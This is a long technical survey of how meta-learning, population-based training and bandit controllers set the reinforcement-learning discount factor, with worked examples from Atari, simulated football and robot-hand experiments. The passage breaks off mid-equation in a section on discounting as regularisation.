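# Discount factors chosen by meta-learning and population-based training in reinforcement learning

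## The discount factor and the ways of choosing it automatically

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, uses numerical rewards to learn which actions to take. Rewards arrive at different times, so the designer must decide how much weight to give a later reward relative to an earlier one. Most agents use a single number between 0 and 1 for this, called the discount factor (γ, or gamma). Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The agent learns to pursue immediate rewards when γ is near 0 and rewards hundreds or thousands of steps away when γ is near 1.

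People usually pick γ by hand and keep it fixed throughout training. Some researchers have instead let a second process choose it based on how well the agent then performs. Most of the main experiments date from 2018 to 2020. They are relevant to whether such a process tends to make agents more or less far-sighted, and to how closely it resembles natural selection, which also acts on organisms that weigh the present against the future.

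### Rewards, returns and horizons in one game

Much of the evidence comes from Atari 2600 console games, which researchers run through a software package called the Arcade Learning Environment. In Seaquest, a typical example, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy craft for points, picks up divers, and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. Surfacing with six divers on board earns a bonus.

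The reward at each step is the points scored in that step, though many agents receive only its sign (−1, 0 or 1) because raw points differ so much from game to game. The policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives a probability to each joystick move in each situation on the screen. An episode is one play of the game, from the start to game over. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, and the value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return it will get from a given state. A submarine with five divers and plenty of oxygen should have a higher value than an empty one about to run out of air, even if neither has just scored.

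Discounting changes the sum. At step t the discounted return is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where R is the reward at each later step. If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the sum comes to 1/(1 − γ). That quantity is the effective horizon, roughly how far ahead rewards still count. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on controlling rotating detonation engines, gives it as a common rule of thumb, with γ = 0.99 corresponding to about 100 steps. There is no cliff at the horizon. With γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 300 steps away keeps 5%.

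Steps can be converted into time if the agent's decision rate is known. The Atari console draws 60 frames a second, and agents normally repeat each action for four frames, so they make 15 decisions a second (*Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, 2016).

| γ | Effective horizon | Time at 15 decisions a second | Present worth of 3 points due in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 1.3 seconds | 0.02 points |
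| 0.99 | 100 steps | 7 seconds | 1.10 points |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 13 seconds | 1.82 points |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 67 seconds | 2.71 points |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 11 minutes | 2.97 points |

The top row is a real setting: the agents in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* trained with γ = 0.95.

The last column concerns a choice in which the submarine can take either 1 point now or 3 points after 100 steps. Waiting is worth 3γ¹⁰⁰, so the two options are equal when γ¹⁰⁰ = 1/3, or γ ≈ 0.989. An agent that learns its task well will take the single point if γ is below that value and wait if γ is above it. The three points are worth 0.40 now at γ = 0.98 and 1.10 at γ = 0.99, so raising γ by 0.01 reverses the agent's choice. Raising γ from 0.50 to 0.51 would hardly matter. Near 1, small differences in γ make large differences in the horizon, which doubles from 50 steps at 0.98 to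 100 at 0.99, so it is usually safer to compare horizons than values of γ.

Comparing horizons in seconds is safer still, because the same γ covers half as many seconds if an agent decides twice as often. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* fixes the horizon in physical time and sets γ so that 1/(1 − γ) equals that horizon divided by the length of a step. Few other papers do this, and a γ of 0.99 reported without the step length may mean a very different horizon in seconds for a robot than for a video game.

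### Bootstrapping

An agent with γ = 0.9999 would need more than 11 minutes of play to observe most of the return that follows a single action. In practice agents rarely wait. They bootstrap, which means that they use their own value estimate in place of rewards they have not yet seen. The simplest version, the n-step return, adds up n real rewards and then the estimated value v of the state S reached at that point:

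Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿv(Sₜ₊ₙ)

The value function's estimate can make up most of the return. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) used IMPALA, a DeepMind training system in which many copies of a game send experience to one learner, and split that experience into stretches of 20 steps. With γ = 0.995 and steady rewards, 20 steps contain about a tenth of the return, and the value function has to estimate the rest.

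A second parameter, λ (lambda), also between 0 and 1, controls bootstrapping more smoothly by blending n-step returns of every length. The blended return g follows a recursive rule:

gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ(1 − λ)v(Sₜ₊₁) + γλgₜ₊₁

The agent counts one real reward and uses the value estimate for the rest when λ = 0, and counts all the real rewards available when λ = 1. For values in between, a real reward k steps later has weight (γλ)ᵏ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the agent therefore learns directly from about 17 steps of reward, although the return it estimates has a horizon of 100 steps.

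γ and λ are easy to confuse because both reduce the weight of distant rewards in the update. But λ mainly changes where the information for the update comes from. A low λ relies more on an estimate that may be wrong, while a high λ relies more on observed rewards, which vary a good deal from one play to the next. Changing γ alters what the agent is trying to maximise, so γ is the more interesting of the two here, though some of the experiments adjust both together.

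### The discount factor and the score

Researchers normally judge an agent by a measure that does not include the γ it learns with. In Atari, the main measure is the score for an episode. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that this score is the undiscounted sum of the episode's rewards, so a point in the last second counts as much as a point in the first. In *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, a survey of automatic tuning, Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) note that researchers across the field often treat γ as a setting that makes training tractable, and then report undiscounted rewards.

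The horizon an agent trains on can be far shorter than the episode it is scored on. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), most Atari work at the time capped an episode at 30 minutes of play, or 27,000 decisions. An agent with γ = 0.99 trains on a horizon of 7 seconds, but its score is summed over the whole episode, up to 30 minutes. The cap also affects the score. In games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so a 30-minute limit yields about six times the score of a 5-minute one.

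Machado and colleagues report that, in experience up to 2017, agents judged on an undiscounted score generally did better when they were trained to maximise discounted rewards. They suggest that discounting discourages an agent from putting off scoring. Xu and colleagues add that many algorithms converge faster with a lower γ, at the risk of ending with a short-sighted policy. So γ works at least partly as a training aid, and its best value has to be found by experiment.

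### Inner and outer loops

Parker-Holder and colleagues describe automatic tuning as two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary learning, which changes the agent's network weights θ under a given γ. The outer loop changes γ, and perhaps other settings, based on how well the inner loop does. The goal is to choose the settings ζ that maximise f(ζ, θ\*), where θ\* are the weights that maximise the inner loop's objective J(θ; ζ). The function f is the outer objective, usually called fitness when a population of agents competes on it.

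The functions f and J need not be the same. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) requires only that they be correlated, and its outer objective in reinforcement learning is the average return per episode. When γ is one of the settings being tuned, f and J should differ. Suppose the outer loop scored each agent by the return discounted at that agent's own γ, in a game that pays 1 point per step. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 would then raise the score from 100 to 200 without any change in play. The outer loop needs a measure that doesn't change with the agent's γ, either the undiscounted score or a return discounted at a fixed reference value.

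Four kinds of outer loop appear in the experiments.

- **A sweep of fixed values** trains a separate agent with each candidate γ and keeps the best. Xu and colleagues did this on 57 Atari games with γ at 0.99, 0.995, 0.998 and 0.999, and got median scores of 144%, 212%, 209% and 115% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human reference player is 100% (these are for episodes that began from positions in human play).
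- **Population-based training (PBT)** trains many agents at once and, at intervals, replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. A copy takes over the strong agent's network weights together with a slightly changed version of its settings, which can include γ.
- **Meta-gradients** use the derivative of the outer objective with respect to γ, taken through the agent's own learning update. The outer loop then moves γ a little in the direction that improves the objective, while a single agent goes on training.
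- **A bandit controller** repeatedly picks one option from a fixed list, such as a list of discount factors, and favours those that have scored well lately. Agent57, a DeepMind system of 2020 and the first to reach human level on all 57 games, used one.

A sweep produces one value of γ for the whole run. The other methods can produce a schedule that changes γ during training. Parker-Holder and colleagues think a schedule matters more in reinforcement learning than elsewhere, because the agent generates its own training data and the data changes as the agent improves. A value that suits the beginning of training may be wrong by the end, and a sweep can only find the best compromise.

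The methods also differ a lot in how much computation they need. Xu and colleagues put the extra computation for meta-gradients at about 35%, and observed that PBT would multiply the computation by the population size, which was 24 in earlier work with IMPALA. PBT takes no longer if enough machines are available, since the agents train in parallel. A bandit controller adds little computation but has to keep trying every option on its list, so the list has to be short. Meta-gradients require a setting that enters the update smoothly, as γ does, so they can't be used to choose between two optimisers, for example.

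Despite these methods, researchers still set γ by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses 0.99 by default and reports that larger values extended the horizon but made learning somewhat less stable. *XQCfD* (2026), which speeds up training with previously collected data, uses a formula that sets the effective horizon to one fifth of the episode's length and then keeps γ between 0.95 and 0.995. For a half-hour Atari game, one fifth of the episode would be 5,400 steps, but the upper limit on γ would reduce the horizon to 200. Other recent work avoids choosing a single value. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, combine several horizons and adapt the combination as tasks change, while *Q(γ_H)* (2026) learns a separate set of value estimates for each of several discount factors and mixes them differently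 from state to state.

### What "longer" could mean

The claim that selection lengthens horizons can mean at least three things: that γ rises during training, that γ ends above the value people usually set by hand, or that the horizon implied by γ ends near the task's full length. The same experiment can support one of these claims and contradict another.

If an outer loop raises γ from 0.95 to 0.98, the horizon grows from 20 steps to 50, which is still half as long as with the usual hand-set value of 0.99. If it lowers γ from 0.999 to 0.995, the horizon shrinks by a factor of five but is still twice as long as with 0.99. Both final horizons are far shorter than a 30-minute Atari episode. Matching it would take a γ of about 0.99996.

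Each meaning also has a weakness as a test. Whether γ rises depends heavily on where the experimenters started it, since a low starting value leaves more room to rise than to fall. Whether γ ends above the hand-set value depends on which hand-set value is used. IMPALA used 0.99, but the sweep by Xu and colleagues found 0.995 considerably better on the same system. The comparison with the task's full length is the most demanding and least arbitrary of the three, although in Atari that length is partly a time limit that researchers chose.

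There are four main views of how an outer loop affects γ. The first is that selection lengthens horizons, because the outer objective counts late rewards in full and so favours agents that pursue them. The second is that the difficulty of learning from distant rewards with the available time and data keeps γ down. The third is that γ moves in no general direction, because the best horizon varies with the game, the stage of training and even the agent's current state. The fourth is that agents take their horizon from the outer objective, so their final γ mostly reflects how far ahead that objective counts rewards.

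## The view that selection lengthens horizons

The argument for longer horizons starts from a mismatch between what an agent learns to maximise and what the outer loop scores. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes both objectives for teams of simulated players. Apart from some extra rewards, the outer objective is the undiscounted sum of rewards over a match, and the inner objective is the discounted sum. In the football task, the outer objective counts only a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, given on the last step of the match. This reward is too rare and too dependent on chance for an agent to learn from easily, so the agents learn from the inner objective, and the outer loop adjusts it until agents that do well on it also win matches.

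If the agent and the outer loop use the same rewards, the agent's discounted sum equals the outer loop's undiscounted sum at γ = 1. Below 1, the agent undervalues late rewards that the outer loop counts in full, so it will sometimes choose the option that scores worse in the outer loop. Suppose a player who acts 20 times a second can shoot from a distance, with a 10% chance of a goal one second later, or pass, with a 20% chance of a goal after five seconds. If nothing else differs, passing doubles the chance of a goal. But at γ = 0.99 the shot is worth 0.082 and the pass 0.073, so the agent shoots. It will pass only if γ is above about 0.991. Selection on match results should favour agents with γ above that value, provided they can learn how good the pass is.

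Early in training, the agent's value estimates are poor, especially for events far ahead, and a high discount factor γ brings more of that error into every update. Ignoring the distant future loses little at this stage, because the agent could not have predicted it anyway. As the estimates improve, the error shrinks but the distortion from discounting remains. By this reasoning, the best γ rises during training, and selection should raise the population's γ along with it.

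In a toy model with effective horizon H, distortion adds a/H to the agent's loss and estimation error adds bH. The total loss is lowest at H = √(a/b), so if training cuts b to a quarter of its old value, the best horizon doubles. Real losses need not have this shape, but the same reasoning holds whenever a longer horizon reduces distortion and increases estimation error. The best horizon then grows as the agent learns, and it stays finite as long as some error remains. The argument therefore predicts that γ will rise, but all the way to 1 only if the agent has almost no trouble estimating distant rewards.

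### Population-based training step by step

Most of the evidence comes from PBT. In the version that Jaderberg and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, each agent in the population repeats the same loop:

1. The agent trains in the ordinary way, under its current settings.
2. It records its fitness, the average score over its last 10 episodes.
3. Once 1 to 10 million steps have passed since its last comparison, it compares itself with the others. Under one rule, an agent in the bottom 20% picks a random agent from the top 20%. Under another, it picks any agent at random and gives way only if a statistical test shows that the other's recent scores are better.
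4. If it loses the comparison, it overwrites its own network weights and settings with those of the stronger agent.
5. It then mutates the copied settings, multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2 or drawing a fresh value from the original range, and goes back to training.

The agents train without waiting for one another or needing a central program to direct them. PBT tests each new setting on an agent that can already play, so it does not have to train a new agent for every candidate value. The values along one line of descent form the schedule.

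Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with a random search that used the same number of agents. On a set of 3D tasks called DeepMind Lab, PBT raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance, and on four Atari games from 147% to 181%. They also started a new DeepMind Lab run with the settings fixed at the values PBT had reached by the end of an earlier one. This did not match full PBT, so changing the settings during training accounted for some of the gain. Populations of 10 or fewer gave erratic results, and the gains became consistent at around 20.

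None of these runs tuned γ. The most similar setting they tuned was the unroll length, the number of steps of experience that the agent's network processes before each update. On a maze level where the agent had to remember the location of a goal, PBT gradually raised the unroll length, which let the network learn to carry information across more steps. Selection therefore lengthened the timescale of memory, but the weight of later rewards stayed the same.

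Mutating γ directly by 20% works poorly. Multiplying 0.99 by 1.2 gives 1.19, which is not a valid discount factor, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives 0.79, which cuts the horizon from 100 steps to 5. A more sensible rule mutates 1 − γ, so that a 20% change turns a horizon of 100 steps into 83 or 125. The mutation rule determines which values selection compares, so a poor rule could produce a trend in γ by itself.

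### The discount factor in two-a-side football

The clearest report of a rising γ is in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, for which Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents to play a simplified, physically simulated game of two-a-side football. A match ends when either team scores or after 45 seconds. Players choose an action every 0.05 seconds, so a match contains at most 900 decisions, and a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 5 seconds.

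Fitness was an Elo rating, as used in chess, updated from wins, draws and losses. A goal in the 40th second therefore counted the same as one in the first, as the argument requires.

Replacement began after an agent had learned from 2 billion frames of experience, and the agent was then compared with another every 400 million frames. Each time, the program picked the other agent at random and used the two ratings to predict how often the first would win. If the expected win rate was below 0.47, which corresponds to a rating about 21 points lower, the first agent copied the other's network weights. It copied each setting with a probability of 50%, then mutated each one with a probability of 10%, on a multiplicative scale of 0.2. This process is slow, since an agent that had processed 50 billion frames would have been compared only about 120 times.

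γ rose over the course of training in the population with the simplest networks. Two other settings fell: the learning rate of the value function, and the bonus that agents received for acting unpredictably. The population also improved quickly once replacement began. Liu and colleagues interpret the rise in γ as an increasing focus on long-term return, which is what the argument predicts.

The paper plots γ's path, but its text gives neither the starting range nor the final value, so it is better evidence that γ rose than that it reached any particular horizon. Because the paper keeps γ within bounds, the mutation rule may also have affected the rise. If the rule multiplied γ itself by as much as 20%, an upward mutation from 0.99 would stop at the upper bound, while a downward one could leave the player with a horizon of a quarter of a second. Selection would then push γ towards the bound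 simply because small downward steps were rare.

Liu and colleagues also repeated one experiment with three random seeds. They report that the value function's learning rate and the bonus for unpredictability evolved consistently across runs, but they do not mention γ. By their reasoning, a setting that matters little to performance should evolve less consistently, because selection is acting on other things. So the rise in γ may be less robust than the fall in the learning rate.

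### Evolved reward weights

In the same outer loop, PBT also adjusted the weight of each reward according to match results. In most of the experiments, the players had four rewards: one for scoring, a negative one for conceding, one for running towards the ball, and one for sending the ball towards the opponents' goal. The last two are shaping rewards, which are small and frequent and help agents learn early in training.

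The relative weight on running towards the ball soon fell. The penalty for conceding shrank towards zero early in training and grew again late, so the agents first learned to score and only later to defend. At 5 billion steps, a player with the ball always tried to dribble it forward alone, but later it looked for its teammate, and passes of more than 10 metres became much more common.

The passing can't be attributed to γ, because an agent rewarded less for chasing the ball and more for goals will plan further ahead even if its γ stays the same. The players were also getting better at football through ordinary learning.

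An earlier DeepMind experiment shows how much an outer loop can achieve without changing γ. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to steal each other's flags in a game that lasts five minutes, or 4,500 decisions. The researchers fixed γ at 0.99, a horizon of 7 seconds. The outer objective was the probability of winning, and PBT tuned the internal reward for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, along with several other settings.

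With a γ of 0.99, a reward for winning has only 1% of its weight about 31 seconds before the end of the game. Unsurprisingly, a comparison agent rewarded only for the result learned nothing. The agents with evolved rewards won more often than strong human players and learned tactics such as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear.

The evolved rewards probably made up for much of the short horizon. If picking up a flag makes a win more likely, an immediate reward for picking it up can replace a distant reward for winning. This is a problem for the simplest form of the argument. Selecting agents on the final result favours play whose benefits come late, but a higher γ is only one way to get such play. How far γ rises may depend on what else the outer loop can change. Since γ was fixed in Capture the Flag, the experiment can't show whether it would have risen as well.

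### A separate discount factor for each reward

Liu and colleagues suspected that different rewards called for different horizons. In another version of the 2019 football experiment, each reward j had its own weight αⱼ and its own discount factor γⱼ, and the agent maximised

J = E[Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ γⱼᵗ rⱼ,ₜ]

where E stands for the average over many matches and rⱼ,ₜ is the amount of reward j at step t. Their idea was that agents could then pursue goals far into the future while treating the shaping rewards short-sightedly, which would also make the values easier to learn.

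As expected, the discount factors for scoring, for conceding and for sending the ball towards the goal rose during training, while the one for running towards the ball fell soon after the players had learned the basic movements. That seems sensible for football, because running to the ball is useful over the next second or two, and a player that planned a whole match around it would play badly.

But lowering γⱼ for a frequent reward shrinks its total influence as well as its horizon, much as lowering its weight does. Going from γ = 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the discounted return from a steady reward to a tenth. Some of the fall in γⱼ for running may therefore have served to reduce that reward's influence. The rise for sending the ball towards the goal is ambiguous in the same way, because that reward is also frequent. The ambiguity matters less for goals, since at most one can occur in a match, and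 a higher γ mainly makes the player take account of the goal earlier.

The results on performance are mixed. Liu and colleagues (2019) tested their agents against three fixed evaluator teams. The agent with separate discount factors reached an average goal difference of 0.2 after 15 billion steps, compared with 35 billion for a similar agent with a single γ. It ended up weaker than the single-γ agent against these evaluators, but had the highest rating in a tournament of 50,000 matches between the best teams from five populations. The evaluators beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so which agent is stronger depends on its opponents. The agent with separate discount factors also learned a separate value estimate for each reward, so its faster learning can't be attributed to the discount factors alone.

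This result supports the view that selection lengthens horizons, but only for some rewards. γ rose for the rewards closest to the outer objective and fell for a reward that was mainly a training aid. A single γ has to serve all of them, so its rise in the simpler experiment could easily hide opposite changes for different rewards.

### Humanoid players and robot hands

The humanoid football project of 2021 kept the separate discount factors. Its players had 56 controllable joints and chose an action every 30 milliseconds. The researchers trained three populations of 16 for 80 billion steps each, which took about six weeks. γ was among the evolved settings, but the values it reached are not in the text.

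When Liu and colleagues (2021) added two more rewards meant to encourage teamwork, the players ended up worse. They suggest that PBT struggled with the larger number of settings, perhaps because the population was so small. Each extra reward adds a weight and a discount factor, and 16 agents can't try many combinations. In a population of that size, the path of any one γ probably depends a good deal on chance.

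A later robotics experiment does report values of γ, and they are less favourable to the view. In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands to pick up, throw and turn objects. The undiscounted outer objective first measured how precisely the agent could place the object. Once the agent reached the required precision of 1 cm, the objective measured the number of successes in a row, up to 50. γ started at 0.99, the usual hand-set value, which makes this a better test of the view than an experiment in which the population starts with low values.

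The paper lists the final settings of the best agent from one run, in which two arms passed an object between them and turned it to match a target. Its γ was 0.9888, which gives a horizon of 89 steps, down from 100. γ seems to have hardly moved. If the mutation rule worked on 1 − γ, that value changed by a factor of 1.12, about the size of a single small mutation. The reward weights did not shift towards the final goal either. The weight for reaching towards the object grew by 50%, and the reward for a success grew by 32%.

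Petrenko and colleagues also trained populations of 8, 16 and 32 agents on a one-armed version of the task. Only the largest population found solutions with a higher γ, a result they call curious. Its best agent had an unusual strategy. For some targets, it put the object back on the table, turned it there, and picked it up again. This took longer but reduced the risk of dropping the object, which would have ended the episode and prevented any further successes. Each agent in the populations of 16 and 32 had the same amount of experience, so longer training does not explain the difference between those two.

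These results come from one run at each population size, and they don't show whether a higher γ led the agent to the careful strategy or the strategy came first and made a higher γ useful. Either way, a higher γ is of little use to an agent that hasn't learned a patient strategy, so the results suggest a narrower version of the argument, in which selection raises γ when a slower strategy earns more reward and the population is large enough to find it.

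Petrenko and colleagues also point out that even small mutations of γ change the returns that the value function has to predict, which makes it less accurate for a while. For example, moving from 0.99 to 0.9888 lowers the value of a steady stream of rewards by 11%, and the network has to learn the new level. They paused replacement for 50 million steps after a mutation to give agents time to adapt. If the pause was too short, the population would have tended to keep the γ it started with, even if a longer horizon would have been better in the end. So the small change in the two-armed run is evidence against a strong upward pressure on γ, but only weak evidence that 0.99 was already the best value.

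### Schedules that people set by hand

Engineers have also raised γ during training without any outer loop. François-Lavet and colleagues did this on Atari games in 2015, and OpenAI did it when training OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019. BBF, a 2023 Atari agent built to learn from very little play, also raises γ during training.

These schedules fit the reasoning about value estimates, and people kept them because they worked, which is a loose form of selection by performance. But they are weaker evidence about what an automatic process would do, because a person decided in advance that γ should rise and where it should stop, and nothing in the training could have lowered it. A rising schedule that beats a fixed γ also doesn't show that the final value is the best one, since the benefit may come mostly from the low γ at the start.

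### Whether the rise would continue

In its strongest form, the view is that γ would keep rising until the agent's horizon covered the whole task. In these games, that horizon is much longer than the one the usual γ gives.

| Game | Decisions a second | Decisions in a match | Horizon at γ = 0.99 | γ with a horizon as long as the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-a-side football (2019) | 20 | up to 900 | 5 seconds | 0.9989 |
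| Humanoid football (2021) | 33 | 1,500 | 3 seconds | 0.9993 |
| Capture the Flag (2018) | 15 | 4,500 | 7 seconds | 0.9998 |

A rise in γ from a low start does not show that it would keep rising. If the best value for a task is 0.98, γ will rise steadily in a population that starts with values between 0.90 and 0.99 and fall in one that starts between 0.98 and 0.999.

A plot of γ can also look flat near 1 while the horizon is still doubling, which makes it hard to judge whether a rise has stopped. Plotting the horizon itself, or 1 − γ on a logarithmic scale, would avoid this problem.

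A football match ends, so its rewards have a finite sum even without discounting, and γ could mathematically reach 1 in these games. If γ levels off below 1, the likely reason is that agents have difficulty learning from distant rewards. The toy model gives the same result, because its best horizon grows only as fast as the estimates improve. In the sweep of fixed values on Atari, 0.999 did much worse than 0.998, which suggests that the limit on the horizon can be much shorter than the full task.

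A simple but more decisive experiment would start some populations at γ = 0.95 and others at 0.999, mutate 1 − γ by equal factors up and down, and hold the reward weights fixed so that changes in them could not substitute for changes in γ. If the strong version is right, γ should keep rising in the populations that start low and stay high or rise further in those that start high. If all the populations settle at the same value in between, selection is finding the best horizon for the task, and whether it lengthens or shortens the horizon depends on the starting point. Each agent could also carry a dummy setting that is mutated and copied exactly as γ is but has no effect on learning. Any trend in the dummy would come from chance and the mutation rule, so only movement in γ beyond that trend would be evidence of selection on the horizon.

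## The view that learning limits favour a shorter horizon

An agent with γ = 0.999 has a goal closer to the undiscounted score than an agent with γ = 0.99 does, but it must estimate sums of reward over a horizon ten times as long from the same amount of experience. The agent with γ = 0.99 can therefore learn its goal better and achieve a higher undiscounted score.

The toy model with a best horizon of √(a/b) already allows for this trade-off. This view adds the claim that, with the data and networks agents have in practice, the best horizon is much shorter than the task, so selection stops lengthening the horizon well before it reaches the task's full length.

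### Scores at fixed discount factors

Xu and colleagues' sweep on 57 Atari games tests this claim without an outer loop. Their agents trained with a fixed γ for 200 million frames of each game, or about 930 hours of play. Test episodes began either from positions in human play (human starts) or, as in training, after a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing (no-op starts).

| γ | Effective horizon | Median score, human starts | Median score, no-op starts |
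|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps (7 seconds) | 144.4% | 191.8% |
| 0.995 | 200 steps (13 seconds) | 211.9% | 257.1% |
| 0.998 | 500 steps (33 seconds) | 208.5% | 210.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps (67 seconds) | 114.9% | 153.0% |

Both columns peak at 0.995, and both are lower at 0.999 than at the usual 0.99. An outer loop that followed these medians would lengthen the horizon if it started at 0.99 and shorten it if it started at 0.999. It would stop at a horizon between 13 and 33 seconds, in games that can last half an hour.

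The sweep probably understates how well a high γ can perform. Xu and colleagues kept IMPALA's other settings at their published values, which were used with a γ of 0.99. Raising γ makes returns larger and noisier, so 0.999 might have done better with a lower learning rate or longer stretches of experience. The four values are also far apart, and agents that adapted γ during training could score higher still. But retuning would have to improve the results for 0.999 a lot to match those for 0.995.

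### How noise limits the horizon

A simple calculation shows why a long horizon can be expensive. Suppose that every reward includes independent random noise with a variance of 1. Noise that arrives k steps later enters the return with weight γᵏ and adds γ²ᵏ to its variance, so the variance of the whole return is

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

This is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999.

To choose between two actions, the agent must detect the difference between their average returns through this noise. If it averages n returns for each action, the estimated difference has a standard error of √(2σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of one return. A true gap of Δ equals two standard errors when n = 8σ²/Δ², so the number of returns needed is proportional to the variance and inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

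The table applies this to two choices. In the first, one action earns 1 point more immediately and has no later effect, so the gap is 1 at any γ. The second is the submarine's choice between 1 point now and 3 points after 100 steps, where the gap is 3γ¹⁰⁰ − 1.

| γ | Variance of the return | Returns needed per action, immediate choice | Returns needed per action, delayed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
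| 0.99 | 50 | 400 | 42,000 |
| 0.997 | 167 | 1,300 | 900 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 4,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.9999 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the data needed for the immediate choice by ten, but divides the data needed for the delayed choice by about thirty. At 0.99, the delayed points have a discounted value of 1.10, only slightly more than the single immediate point, so the agent needs a very large sample to tell them apart. At 0.98, it needs only about 560 returns, but it learns to take the single point, which gives the worse score.

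The delayed choice is easiest to learn when γ is about 0.997, which gives a horizon between three and four times as long as the delay, so noise doesn't always favour a short horizon. The best γ for a whole game would depend on its mix of choices. If most of them have immediate consequences, a high γ makes those choices harder to learn and helps only with the few whose consequences are delayed.

Agents that bootstrap replace much of this noise with errors in the value function. These errors are harder to calculate, but some theory describes how they grow with γ.

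### Overfitting with a long horizon

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that estimates from data how its actions change the state, then computes the best policy for that estimated model. The task evaluates the policy with a fixed discount factor, γ_eval, but the agent may plan with a lower one. The paper shows that a lower γ can produce a better policy even with unlimited computation.

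Their explanation is based on counting the policies that could be best. They hold the states, actions and rewards fixed and consider every possible way in which actions might change the state. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is best in every case, ignoring ties. As γ rises, any policy that could be best before still can be, and others join them. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be best when γ is close enough to 1. Having more candidates makes it more likely that one of them looks best only because of accidents in the data, which is known as overfitting.

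The set of policies that are best in some world never loses a member as γ rises, because a high γ in a slow world is equivalent to a low γ in a fast one. Any policy that is best in some world at γ = 0.9 is also best at γ = 0.99 in a slower version of that world, where at each step the state stays the same with a probability of 91% and otherwise changes as before. Every policy is worth ten times as much in the slow world at γ = 0.99 as in the original at γ = 0.9, so the same policy is best in both.

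Jiang and colleagues also derived a limit on how much value the agent can lose. It is easier to read in terms of effective horizons, H for planning and H_eval for the task. If the agent has n samples of each action in each state, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ R_max × [(H_eval − H) + 2H² √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n)]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and K is the number of states times the number of actions times the number of policies that can be best at that γ. The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon. The second is the loss from overfitting, which grows at least as fast as H² and shrinks as data accumulate. If K stayed the same, the H that minimises the total would be proportional to √n, so doubling the best horizon would take four times as much data. Because K grows with γ, the best horizon lengthens a little more slowly than that.

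The formula is a poor guide to actual numbers. With 10 states, 2 actions, all 1,024 policies, a γ_eval of 0.99 and δ = 5%, the full horizon of 100 steps becomes the best choice only at about a million samples of each action in each state, and few problems of that size need that much data. The formula is useful for showing that the best horizon lies between the extremes and lengthens with more data.

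Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and 2 actions. The agent learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of 10 steps each, and γ_eval was 0.99. The best planning γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every problem. Even with 50 trajectories, the average best γ was below 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of less than 3 steps.

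However, these random problems suit short horizons unusually well. Each action leads to one of five states picked from the ten, so the agent's first action hardly matters after a few steps. In Seaquest, by contrast, a submarine that goes too deep with little oxygen may be unable to surface in time. The rise in the best discount factor with more data is therefore a better guide to other tasks than the low values themselves.

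In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues used a small outer loop to choose γ. They split the data into three parts, planned on two of them with each candidate γ, and evaluated the resulting policy on the third. After doing this for each part in turn, they kept the γ with the best average. No fixed γ did best at every amount of data, but this procedure came close to the best one each time. It picked short horizons when data were scarce and longer ones when data were plentiful. They warn that the evaluation can be biased when it uses few data, because a small sample can make the environment look less random than it is, and a short-sighted policy may then score too well.

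Limited computation has a similar effect. In another experiment, the agent had an accurate simulator and chose each move by simulating possible futures to a limited depth. The agent always earned the most reward at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000. The episodes typically lasted hundreds of steps, while the depths tested went up to about 20.

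### A lower discount factor as a penalty on large values

Most of the agents that outer loops have tuned don't plan with a model. They learn a value function directly, and in the simplest version each update moves v(S) towards the one-step return, R + γv(S′), where S′ is the next state. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed what lowering γ does to this update. If γₑ is the higher discount factor that the task calls for, the size of the correction can be rewritten as

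R + γv(S′) − v(S) = (γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)R + γₑv(S′) − v(S) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)v(S)]

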